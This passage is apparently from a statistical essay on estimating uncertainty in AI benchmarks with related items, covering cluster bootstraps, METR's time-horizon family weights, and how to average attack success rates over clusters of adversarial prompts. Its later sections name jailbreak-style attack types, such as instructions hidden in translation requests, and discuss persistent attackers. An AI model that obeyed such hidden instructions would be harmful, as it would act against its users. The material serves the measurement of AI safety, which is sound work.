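The cluster bootstrap works well when there are many clusters. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, recommend it for tests that put each question to a model in many wordings. Each question is then a cluster, and their examples have 178 to 500 questions with 20 wordings each.

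MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) say in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that there is no "magic number" of clusters that is always enough. In their experience, the usual clustered standard errors can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. The worst cases include samples in which one cluster dominates. In a simulation they cite, where one cluster contained half of the observations, tests that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them almost 50% of the time, even with 201 clusters.

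About half of all US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so studies of corporate law that cluster companies by state have one very large cluster. SWE-bench Verified is similar, with 46% of its tasks from Django and only 12 clusters in total.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend two better methods. One is a clustered standard error calculated by leaving out one cluster at a time, and the other is a different bootstrap that keeps all the clusters but randomly flips the signs of their errors. An evaluator can also use a t-distribution, as Inspect allows, but with two clusters this means multiplying the standard error by 12.7 instead of 1.96. With only one repository, a clustered standard error can't be calculated, because there is no way to estimate how much repositories differ.

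### Borrowing the variance from a pilot

Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, either a pilot study or earlier results on the same benchmark. The evaluator then uses ρ to calculate the design effect and multiplies the ordinary standard error by its square root. This works even when the test has only one source, because the information about differences between sources comes from outside the test.

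On GSM-Symbolic, the widened intervals had coverage between 0.93 and 0.98 when several problems shared a template. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 0.94 or 0.95, even in the design with a single repository, where the cluster bootstrap had failed completely. The single-repository result was partly luck, because the correction overestimated the spread there.

Medical researchers have long used pilot studies to plan trials, but Eldridge, Costelloe and colleagues (2015), in *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?*, concluded that pilots are usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely enough. Qiu found the same with small pilots on GSM-Symbolic. With six original questions, 90% of the predictions of the ten-template spread were between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15 questions, the range was 11% too low to 16% too high.

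AI evaluators have an advantage when earlier results are public. On SWE-bench Verified, three previous submissions were enough for a median error of 1% in the two-repository design, with no extra model calls. The pilot on GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for a full 100-problem evaluation. Such a pilot is worth running only if the evaluator will reuse its ρ many times, for example to test successive versions of a model.

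A value of ρ estimated from one model could be badly wrong for another, since ρ differed tenfold between SWE-bench submissions. Qiu's experiments don't fully address this risk, because the GSM-Symbolic pilot and test used the same model, and the SWE-bench submissions all attempted the same tasks, often with related systems.

The results so far are for pass@1, the chance that a model solves a problem in a single attempt. The correction worked much less well for *pass@16*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts. The widened intervals had coverage of only 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten. The pilot estimates of ρ had a median of 0.28 but ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions were in the pilot.

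Qiu suggests two possible causes. The first is that 15 questions are too few to estimate ρ for a score like pass@16. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a problem has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and at 20% the chance is 97%. Small differences in ability on hard problems therefore change the score a lot, while large differences on easier ones barely change it. A pilot with 24 questions raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82, which supports this explanation but leaves a shortfall. The second possible cause is the finite pool, but Qiu has no version of the corrected formula for pass@16 that could test this.

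An earlier version of the analysis made the correction for pass@16 look better. GSM-Symbolic often has several templates based on the same original question, one at each level of difficulty. Qiu first divided the templates into pilot and test sets within each level, so most of the questions in the pilot also appeared in the test set at another level. Dividing by original question removed the overlap and reduced coverage from 0.87 to 0.85 with 20 templates and from 0.80 to 0.76 with ten. Some of this reduction may be because the new pilot had fewer questions. The results for pass@1 hardly changed.

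### When the formula fits for another reason

Accurate predictions do not prove that shared sources cause the correlation. Qiu showed this with MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems and no labels for shared templates or texts. Qiu sorted the problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, then drew each test from only 12 of the groups.

Treating the groups as clusters gave a ρ of 0.40. Based on the design effect, the standard deviation should have been 3.14 times that of a test with a fixed mix of groups, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the intervals raised their coverage from 0.58 to 0.95. This looks like strong evidence of clustering by source.

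Scores varied because some tests had more hard problems than others. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty levels the same in every test, ordinary intervals had coverage of 0.99 without correction. The design effect will fit whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason.

An evaluator can remove the variation due to subject and difficulty by fixing their mix when designing the test, but can reduce the variation between templates only by adding more templates. Qiu therefore recommends fixing the mix first and then estimating ρ for whatever sources still vary.

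### Do models do worse on new versions of old problems?

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 language models on 100 questions from GSM8K and on 50 new variants of each question. The models generally did worse on the variants. The paper became well known for taking this as a sign that they could not truly reason and relied on patterns from their training data.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models. They fitted a hierarchical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty and calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models.

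The other 12 models may also have been affected. Each model's score on the original questions depends on 100 problems, so one answer changes it by a percentage point, and a small drop would be hard to detect however many variants there were. Eight significant results are also more than the one that chance would produce on average in 20 tests. But all 20 models answered questions from the same 100 templates, so their similar declines are not independent evidence.

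Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in the variants were larger on average than those in the original questions, although *GSM-Symbolic* says the ranges were chosen to be close to the originals. A clustering correction could not fix this difference. When they accounted for the larger numbers, the drop was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight remaining models, so part of the decline may reflect harder arithmetic. All the models in the reanalysis came from the original study and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the reasoning of current systems.

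### Ranking the top models on DiagnosticIQ

The same issue affects model rankings. In *DiagnosticIQ*, a benchmark of maintenance advice, the clustering analysis covers 5,180 questions made from 118 rules. Questions from the same rule have an average correlation (ρ) of 0.896, so the full set is equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions, depending on the model.

These figures are hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. If ρ were 0.9, then for most rules a model would get nearly all the questions right or nearly all wrong. For a model that scores 75% overall, the standard deviation of its success rates across rules would be about 41 percentage points. The observed standard deviation averaged 22 points, and models scored exactly 0% or 100% on only 7.3% of rules. This suggests a ρ between 0.2 and 0.25.

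The paper also calculated intervals directly from each model's average on each rule. They were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary intervals, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample of roughly 500. The published ρ may measure the reliability of a rule's average rather than the correlation between single questions, which is much lower. If single questions had a correlation of 0.2, the average of 44 questions would have a reliability of about 0.92.

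A margin of error of about 4 points is therefore more plausible than the 7.5 points implied by the published ρ. It is still too wide to separate the leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 (75.9%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (75.0%) and GPT-5.4 (73.8%), whose scores are averaged over rules.

Paired comparisons are more precise but led to the same conclusion. A test that treated every question as independent gave a P-value of 0.15 for the difference between the top two models, so the difference was not significant even before any correction. Treating each rule as one observation raised the P-value to 0.51. No comparison between the four closest leading models was significant at the level of rules.

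*DiagnosticIQ* also ranks the models with Elo ratings, which are based on how often one model answers a question correctly when another does not. The paper describes Claude Opus 4.6 as having a clear lead, at 29 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35 ahead of GPT-5.4. But the intervals for these ratings, about 15 points either side, came from resampling questions. If resampling the rules instead widened them as much as it widened the accuracy intervals, they would be about 50 points either side, and the lead would no longer be clear.

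The order of the next two models depends on the weighting. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 1.3 points when every question counted equally, but lost by 1.2 points when every type of equipment counted equally. Air-handling units account for 58% of the benchmark's questions. Claude Opus 4.6 came first under all four of the paper's weightings. This shows that its lead doesn't depend on the weights, but not that it would keep the lead on new rules, because all four weightings use the same answers to questions from the same 118 rules.

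## Task families in METR's time-horizon estimates

METR, a research non-profit, corrects for related tasks by giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones and by resampling whole groups to calculate its error bars.

METR is best known for measuring the *time horizon* of AI models. It times skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model usually works several times faster. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving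 rapidly* that the capabilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, partly as a guide to risk. They warn that sufficiently capable AI systems could develop weapons or copy themselves outside human control, both of which would require long, complex work without help. Many leading developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities. METR prioritizes evaluations that inform judgments about autonomous AI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one such evaluation, in which METR examined GPT-5 before release for the risk of a catastrophic loss of control.

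### How METR weights its tasks

The suite in the March 2025 paper had 170 tasks, which METR sorted into families. One family, for example, asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes. Because success within a family is correlated, Kwa and colleagues give each task a weight of

1/√n,

where n is the number of tasks in its family. The family's total weight is then n × 1/√n = √n, so nine crossword tasks count as much as three unrelated tasks.

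METR uses these weights when it fits a curve to a model's results:

probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's success rate on each task, giving some tasks more weight than others. The model attempts each task about eight times, but METR enters the results as a single success rate, so extra attempts do not give a task extra weight.

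The square-root rule reduces the weight of the shortest tasks. The suite's 66 single-step tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, made up 39% of all tasks but came from only five families. If every family in a given part of the suite had the same number of tasks, the rule would reduce the single-step tasks' share of the total weight to about 20%. Giving every family equal weight would reduce it to about 9%.

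Even so, the weights hardly affect the results. In a March research note, METR (2026) found that dropping them changed time horizons by less than 10%. Kwa and colleagues also tried weighting all tasks equally and all families equally, and found that the growth trend, in which horizons doubled about every seven months, changed little. The weights matter only if large families are unusually easy or hard for a model, given how long their tasks take people. This is the same covariance condition as for citation averages, applied to distances from the fitted curve.

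In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and uses the same basic method (METR, 2026). The March note again weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, across about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each.

This weight has the same form as modified fractional counting with k = 2, which gives each of a paper's N authors a credit of 1/√N. There is no evidence that METR borrowed the formula, and Kwa and colleagues cite no work on citation counting.

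METR's weights are a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all task families equally, as Nguyen and Fithian explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Splitting a family in half would raise its total weight by 41%, compared with 100% if all families counted equally.

### When a square root is right

Nguyen and Fithian call the square-root rule a heuristic, but it can also be the most precise choice. Suppose that every task has the same expected score and the same variance σ², that two tasks in one family have correlation ρ, and that families are independent of each other. The average score of a family with m tasks then has variance

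v = (σ²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If family j has a share Wⱼ of the total weight, the variance of the overall average is ΣWⱼ²vⱼ. Moving a tiny amount of weight δ from family 1 to family 2 changes this by about 2δ(W₂v₂ − W₁v₁). When the variance is as small as possible, no such move can reduce it, so Wⱼvⱼ must be the same for every family. Each family's weight is therefore proportional to 1/vⱼ. Since σ² is the same for all of them,

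best total weight for a family ∝ m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

This is the family's effective sample size. It is m when ρ is 0, so every task should count equally, and 1 when ρ is 1, so every family should. It equals √m when 1 + (m − 1)ρ = √m. Because m − 1 = (√m − 1)(√m + 1), this happens at

ρ = 1 / (√m + 1).

The table gives the best total weight for a family, relative to a family with one task:

| Tasks in family | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | Square-root rule | ρ at which the rule is best |
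|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.18 |

No single value of ρ makes the rule exactly right for families of every size. For a fixed ρ above zero, the best weight levels off at 1/ρ as the family grows, while √m keeps rising.

The rule would be far off for the maths templates Qiu studied. Their ρ was 0.74, so nine problems from one template should have a total weight of only 1.3. The rule is more accurate for SWE-bench Verified, where Kwa and colleagues applied it by treating each software repository as a family. For Django, with about 230 tasks, the rule works best when ρ is about 0.06, and Qiu estimated it at 0.037.

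An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can use the square root as a hedge. Suppose a suite has 40 families with one task each and ten families with nine tasks each, and a model succeeds half the time. The true standard error, in percentage points, would be:

| ρ | Equal weight per task | Square-root rule | Equal weight per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

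At either extreme, the square-root rule gives a standard error about 15% larger than the best weighting does. Weighting tasks equally can make the standard error 59% larger, and weighting families equally can make it 46% larger.

This calculation is only a rough guide to METR's estimates, because METR fits a curve instead of taking an average. The relevant ρ is the correlation that remains after the curve accounts for task length, since a model may fail two tasks in the same family simply because both are long.

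Tasks also differ in how they affect the curve. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then fall more steeply. If large families are easier or harder than small ones, changing the weights also changes the quantity being estimated, so precision alone isn't enough to choose the weights.

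### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR calculates its intervals with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. It resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and then recalculates the weights and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times to get a 95% interval.

An early version of METR's code did not recalculate the weights. Kwa and colleagues used fixing this bug as one of a few tests based on METR's own work. A METR programmer fixed the bug in 20 minutes. An outside contractor took 113 minutes, and the solution still needed changes. Three AI models of the time failed on all 15 attempts.

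The weights cannot replace the bootstrap. In the example with 50 families, an analyst who used square-root weights but treated tasks as independent would report a standard error of 5.1 points whatever the value of ρ. The true standard error is 6.0 points if ρ is 0.25 and 8.1 if ρ is 1.

The bootstrap can't replace the weights either, because it measures how much an estimate might vary but doesn't change the estimate itself. If METR dropped the weights and kept the bootstrap, the 66 shortest tasks would again carry 39% of the total weight, and the interval would describe the uncertainty of the estimate made without METR's weights.

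The bootstrap matters much more to METR's results than the weights do. In Time Horizon 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Dropping the weights makes a difference of less than 10%.

Resampling at every level makes the intervals somewhat too wide. The differences between families' average scores already include some variation between tasks and attempts, so resampling tasks and attempts as well counts part of that variation twice. With nine tasks per family and a ρ of 0.25, resampling tasks as well as families would add about 11% to the standard error. However, only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, so estimates for the strongest models may depend on few families, which can make a bootstrap unreliable.

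The bootstrap also treats human completion times as exact. METR had measured times for only five of those 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

METR's intervals show how much a model's horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks. They are too wide for comparisons in which the tasks stay the same. When METR moved its evaluations to the Inspect software, for example, the new horizons all fell within the old intervals. But paired tests on the same tasks showed that two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, had scored significantly higher on the old software.

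Using the same tasks for every model also makes the estimated growth trend more precise. If METR happens to choose families that are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises, so the trend changes less than the individual horizons do. The original estimate of the doubling time was 212 days, with an interval from 171 to 249, or about 19% either way, whereas METR's intervals for individual models often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

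The estimated trend can change when the mix of tasks changes, even if every model is tested on the same tasks. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap doesn't account for such a change, because it draws only from the task families already in the suite.

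### A model in place of the weights

Nguyen and Fithian replace the square-root weights with a hierarchical model of how difficult each task is for AI:

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect.

The first term is a flexible curve that predicts difficulty from human time. All tasks in a family share the same family effect, and each task also has its own task effect. The model uses the data to estimate how much each effect varies. These estimates determine how much information a second task from the same family adds, so an analyst doesn't have to choose a weight in advance.

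The model also allows attempts at the same task to be correlated. If they were independent and METR's type of curve were right, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so repeated attempts add much less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

To test the model, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families in Time Horizon 1.1 into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The new model scored better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 of their measures.

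This is not strong evidence against the square-root weights, because much of the improvement came from changing the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian also tested a simpler model that keeps the weights and changes only the shape, and it too scored better on all 12 measures. The new shape fits better because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI.

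## Adversarial prompts that resemble one another

To apply METR's corrections, an evaluator must know which family each task belongs to. Sets of adversarial prompts, which are written to trick a language model into unsafe behaviour, often have no family labels. The people who compile them may write some prompts from scratch, copy others and reword whatever worked before, without recording which prompts came from which. An evaluator then has to infer the clusters from how models respond or from the text of the prompts.

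### Clusters in the responses

Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for groups of questions that the same language models did well on. For each question in four general benchmarks, they recorded which of 8 to 14 models did well, then measured how similar these records were between questions. They compared the records with versions in which each model's results were shuffled across questions, which keeps the model's average score but breaks any link between questions. The real records fell into clearer groups than the shuffled ones on all four benchmarks.

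This doesn't prove that the questions were redundant, because unrelated questions of varying difficulty would give the same result. Some questions are harder than others for every model, and shuffling removes that pattern too. The naive standard error already accounts for differences in difficulty between independent questions.

Siska and colleagues also found that reweighting the questions could move a model by up to five places in the rankings. When they drew 100,000 sets of random weights, scores on three of the benchmarks changed by up to 10%. On ANLI, a set of 1,200 reasoning questions that people wrote to fool language models, the top two models swapped places under about half the weightings.

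These changes are about as large as sampling error alone would produce. Drawing weights this way is called the Bayesian bootstrap. For 1,200 independent questions and a score between 50% and 75%, the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws would typically be 11 to 13 points apart. The result is a good reason to distrust small gaps on a leaderboard, but it would be much the same if no two questions were related.

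A newer project, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied a method from educational testing to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The method estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Using only 1% to 3% of the questions, the method could predict models' performance. Most of the questions therefore add little to a comparison between models, though they may still help find particular failures.

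### Clusters in the wording

Inferring clusters of prompts from responses requires results from many models. Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, infer them from the text of the prompts instead. A separate language model converts each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so prompts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

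They first checked whether the embeddings form groups. They plotted one set of prompts using principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce many dimensions to a few, and saw no clear groups. A second technique, t-SNE, showed distinct groups. They report similar dependence between prompts in three other sets. The t-SNE groups are weak evidence because t-SNE can show apparent groups even in random data.

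The method then works as follows:

1. It draws a number of clusters, S, from a prior distribution, because nobody knows the true number.
2. It starts with every prompt in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters until S remain.
3. It assumes that all prompts in cluster k have the same probability of success, pₖ, and that every value of pₖ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After s successes in M attempts, pₖ has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + M − s) distribution.
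4. It averages the clusters with equal weight, so the overall success rate is (1/S) × Σpₖ.
5. It repeats this thousands of times and gives more weight to values of S that fit the results better.

(Success here means that the attack succeeded, so it is a failure for the model under test.)

In the last step, the results influence the number of clusters. If two similar prompts each succeed in 5 of 25 attempts, the data favour a shared success probability over separate ones by about 3.6 to 1. If one prompt succeeds 5 times and the other 15 times, the data favour separate probabilities by about 20 to 1. The order in which prompts merge still depends only on the embeddings.

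The prior for S is a weakness in large suites. For n prompts, it is

S = the smaller of n and B + 1, where B ~ Binomial(50n, 0.01).

Llewellyn and colleagues describe this prior as relatively diffuse, but its mean is about one cluster for every two prompts. With 100 prompts from ten templates, the number of clusters, S, would average about 51, and the chance of drawing ten or fewer is about one in a trillion. The sampler would never try the correct number, however well it fitted the results, and would split prompts from the same template into several clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues say evaluators can adapt the prior if they have a rough idea of the number of clusters, and for a large suite they would need to.

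The starting assumption about pₖ also matters, because it pulls every cluster's estimated success rate towards 50%. If a cluster has only one prompt and the attack fails in all 25 attempts, the estimate is 1/27, or 3.7%. Averaging many such clusters doesn't remove this bias, because their estimates are all pulled upwards.

### One template with many variants

If every cluster has equal weight, each prompt in a cluster of m prompts has a weight proportional to 1/m. Fractional counting similarly gives each author of a paper with m authors 1/m of the credit.

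Suppose a suite has ten templates. Nine have 10 variants each, and these attacks succeed 10% of the time. The tenth has 110 variants, which succeed 80% of the time. The average over the 200 prompts is

(90 × 0.1 + 110 × 0.8) / 200 = 48.5%,

and the average over the ten templates is

(9 × 0.1 + 0.8) / 10 = 17%.

Like the full counting bonus, the gap of 31.5 points equals the covariance between cluster size and success rate divided by the mean cluster size. The mean size is 20, the mean success rate is 0.17, and the mean of size times success rate is 9.7. The covariance is therefore 9.7 − (20 × 0.17) = 6.3, and 6.3 / 20 = 0.315.

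Kahan and colleagues point out that the way researchers run a trial can produce this kind of link between cluster size and outcome (informative cluster size). For example, a hospital that treats patients better may also be better at recruiting them.

In adversarial testing, the size of a cluster of similar prompts could easily be linked to its success rate. People who find an attack that works have a reason to write more versions of it, which would make the largest clusters the most successful and raise the item-weighted rate. But if an attack is famous enough to have hundreds of published variants, developers have probably trained their models to resist it, and the item-weighted rate may be lower than the cluster-weighted one.

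The choice of average also affects how much credit a developer gets for fixing a problem. If the developer blocks the tenth template completely and changes nothing else, the item-weighted rate falls from 48.5% to 4.5%, while the cluster-weighted rate falls from 17% to 9%. By the item-weighted rate, the model looks almost eleven times safer, although nine of the ten templates work as well as before.

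### Tests on four kinds of attack

Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. The prompts are meant to make a model output raw control codes, stray from a repetitive task, follow instructions hidden in a translation request, or recommend software packages that do not exist. They ran each prompt 25 times on two small language models, each with 2.8 billion parameters.

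Because they did not know the true success rates, they tested the method by fitting it to some of the prompts and predicting the results for the rest, assigning each new prompt to the nearest cluster. They compared this with a version that puts all prompts in a single cluster. Clustering gave better predictions for all four attacks on both models. The improvement was largest for the control-code attack, whose prompts overlapped most. On a logarithmic score where higher is better, the smallest gain was from −75 to −48 and the largest was from −567 to −97.

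The single-cluster version is a weak baseline because it assumes every prompt is equally effective. Almost any method that lets success rates vary might outperform it. A harder test would keep the number and sizes of the clusters but assign prompts to them at random. If the real clusters still predicted better than the random ones, the improvement would have to come from the wording.

### Intervals that become narrower

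A correction for related prompts would normally widen an interval, but this method can make it narrower, because it treats the observed clusters as the only ones of interest. For a given set of clusters, the variance of the overall rate is approximately

(1/S²) × Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/Mₖ,

where Mₖ is the number of attempts in cluster k. How much the success rates differ from one cluster to another doesn't enter the formula. With enough repeated attempts, the variance approaches zero even if there are only three clusters and their success rates are 5%, 20% and 90%. Uncertainty about the number of clusters adds some width, since different groupings give different averages, but it is no substitute for the missing variation between clusters.

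In the example with ten templates, suppose that an evaluator knows the clusters and that all variants of a template are equally effective. The standard error of the cluster-weighted rate is then:

| Target quantity | Answers per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| These ten templates | 1 | 2.9 |
| These ten templates | 25 | 0.6 |
| Templates of this kind in general | 1 | 7.6 |
| Templates of this kind in general | 25 | 7.0 |

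With 25 answers per prompt, the naive interval for the average over all 200 prompts would be about 44% to 53%. The method would give an interval of about 16% to 18%. That interval is right for the ten templates, but another evaluator with ten new templates could easily get 10% or 30%. Even the figure of 7.0 is rough, because it depends heavily on one unusual template.

A narrow interval could be correct if Llewellyn and colleagues only wanted to know how often these attacks succeed. Similarly, NIST found that simple averages gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark. But Llewellyn and colleagues say that their intervals give a more reliable indication of future performance, and that their method quantifies uncertainty at the level of topics. Their intervals are too narrow for attacks on new topics.

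The assumption that all prompts in a cluster are equally effective also narrows the intervals. If one prompt succeeds 25 times out of 25 and a similar one fails all 25 times, the method treats the pooled cluster as 50 independent attempts with a 50% success rate, even though the two prompts behave differently. The method can account for the difference only by putting them in separate clusters, which gives each prompt a full cluster's weight. If this happens often in a suite, the estimate moves back towards the item-weighted mean.

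A standard remedy for both problems is a hierarchical model, in which each prompt's success rate varies around the rate for its cluster, and the cluster rates vary around an overall rate. The interval for the overall rate then reflects how much clusters differ. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this kind of model for small benchmarks.

### Similar wording and shared failure

The method also assumes that prompts with similar meanings succeed or fail together. Llewellyn and colleagues cite the study by Siska and colleagues as support for grouping prompts, but that study offers only limited support. Questions with similar text had significantly more similar results in only one of its four benchmarks, a test of summarising news articles.

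ANLI includes people's explanations of why a model got each question wrong. Siska and colleagues found that questions with similar explanations had similar results, even though similarity between the questions themselves made no difference. Several of the explanations were that the model could not do the arithmetic. A model can therefore fail two questions about completely different subjects if both need a skill it lacks.

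For adversarial prompts, the equivalent of a missing skill may be a weakness to a particular technique. A model that follows instructions hidden in a translation task may follow them whatever they are about. Llewellyn and colleagues' method appeared to group the prompts about software packages by what the code was supposed to do. This may work well when every prompt uses the same type of attack, but in a suite that mixes techniques, grouping by subject could separate prompts on which a model fails for the same reason.

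Prompts with the same meaning can also have different outcomes. Kaur cites research in which models refused a harmful request in one form but complied with an equivalent request in another. An embedding would probably put both requests in the same cluster, and an evaluator who kept only one of them might miss the failure.

Some suites have both kinds of overlap. *Thomson* builds its suite by applying fixed attack techniques to base prompts, so each variant shares its subject with some prompts and its technique with others. Each variant therefore belongs to more than one cluster, like a paper with several authors. The multiway formula for authors and papers could apply here, with subjects and techniques as the two groupings, if there are enough of each.

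An evaluator can test whether similarly worded prompts tend to fail together. With repeated answers to every prompt, the evaluator can easily estimate the intraclass correlation within the proposed clusters. If it is near zero, the clusters don't help in calculating the error bar, however sensible they look.

### When the labels are known

Hierarchical models are simpler to use when evaluators know the clusters. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework from AISI for results in nested groups, such as questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within subject areas. The evaluator supplies the group labels, and the model estimates a success rate for each group and overall.

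The first example from Luettgau and colleagues is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, which got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78%, because reasoning questions outnumber coding questions by more than five to one. The average of the two subject-area scores is about 66%. HiBayES estimates overall performance as midway between the two areas, which they describe as the intuitive answer.

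Equal weighting is intuitive if coding and reasoning matter equally, but the hierarchical model produces it for a different reason. In a simple model of this type, a cluster's weight is proportional to its effective sample size, m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With thousands of questions per cluster and a large gap between the clusters, the weights are almost equal.

With smaller clusters, the estimate can fall anywhere between the two averages. Applying the same weights to the ten templates gives:

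| ρ used for the weights | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (item-weighted) | 48.5% |
| 0.01 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 (cluster-weighted) | 17% |

Kahan and colleagues warn about this bias in hierarchical models, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. The 37% success rate depends on how strongly outcomes are correlated, which is unrelated to how much each template matters for safety. It is neither the rate for the average prompt nor the rate for the average template. It is safer to choose the weights explicitly and then calculate a standard error that allows for the clusters.

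Two subject areas are also too few to estimate how much performance varies between areas in general, so the interval for overall performance depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues chose a prior under which areas typically differ by about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, but the two areas differed by about 1.8.

Another example from Luettgau and colleagues addresses unequal prompts within a cluster. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, most tasks were solved on every attempt or on none. The researchers therefore used a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own success rate, rather than one that assumes a common rate for similar tasks. The method for unlabelled prompts could use the same approach within each cluster.

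### Which average a safety claim needs

Neither average is right for every claim about safety. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that an attack success rate means little without a *threat model*, which specifies what counts as a harmful response, how often each harmful goal comes up, and what the attacker can do. The measured rate estimates a quantity that the threat model defines.

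An estimate of how often a deployed system will do something harmful should weight each template by how often people make requests like it. Suppose requests resembling the tenth template are 2% of the real total and the other nine templates represent the rest equally well. The expected rate is then 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.8, or 11.4%, which is lower than either average.

The cluster-weighted mean suits a claim about breadth, such as how well a model resists the average known type of attack. But neither average measures the risk from a persistent attacker, who needs only one success. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries each template in the example ten times would succeed at least once on 69% of the templates on average. An attacker who knows which template works best would succeed 80% of the time on the first try. The relevant number for that threat is the highest success rate,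 which is hidden when it is averaged with the rates of weaker attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that mix success rates over many attempts with success rates on a single attempt. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack, based on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and 31% for a rival attack, based on a single response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the two figures do not show which attack is better.

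The method of Llewellyn and colleagues could cause a subtler mismatch. They used it to compare nine language models with different architectures, and it estimates the number of clusters separately for each one. Two models that receive identical prompts can get different clusters and therefore different weights, so part of the gap between their success rates could come from the weighting. Using the same clusters for every model would prevent this.

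With fixed clusters, the choice of average often matters less for comparing two models than for judging either one. Kahan and colleagues show that a difference between two averages is the same under both weightings unless the difference varies with cluster size. If a second model is 5 points less vulnerable to every template, it is 5 points better on either average, even though the tenth template is much larger and more successful than the others. The two averages give different results when an improvement is concentrated in large or small clusters, as when the developer blocks only the tenth template.

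Evaluators can also avoid the choice by making all the clusters the same size. One of the prompt sets that Chouldechova and colleagues examined has ten prompts for each of 16 types of prohibited content, so the average over prompts equals the average over types. But equal sizes do not make the prompts valid. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the relevant policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high "attack success rate" for that category is weak evidence about safety under any weighting.

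## Safety tests with few or no observed failures

Safety tests often find no failures. If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a test, every standard error calculated from the results is zero, including Miller's clustered one. Resampling the results also gives a standard error of zero, because every resample contains only refusals.

When a model refuses all 520 requests, a standard error of zero overstates how certain the result is. A model that fails once in every 1,000 requests would pass the whole test 59% of the time.

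### The rule of three

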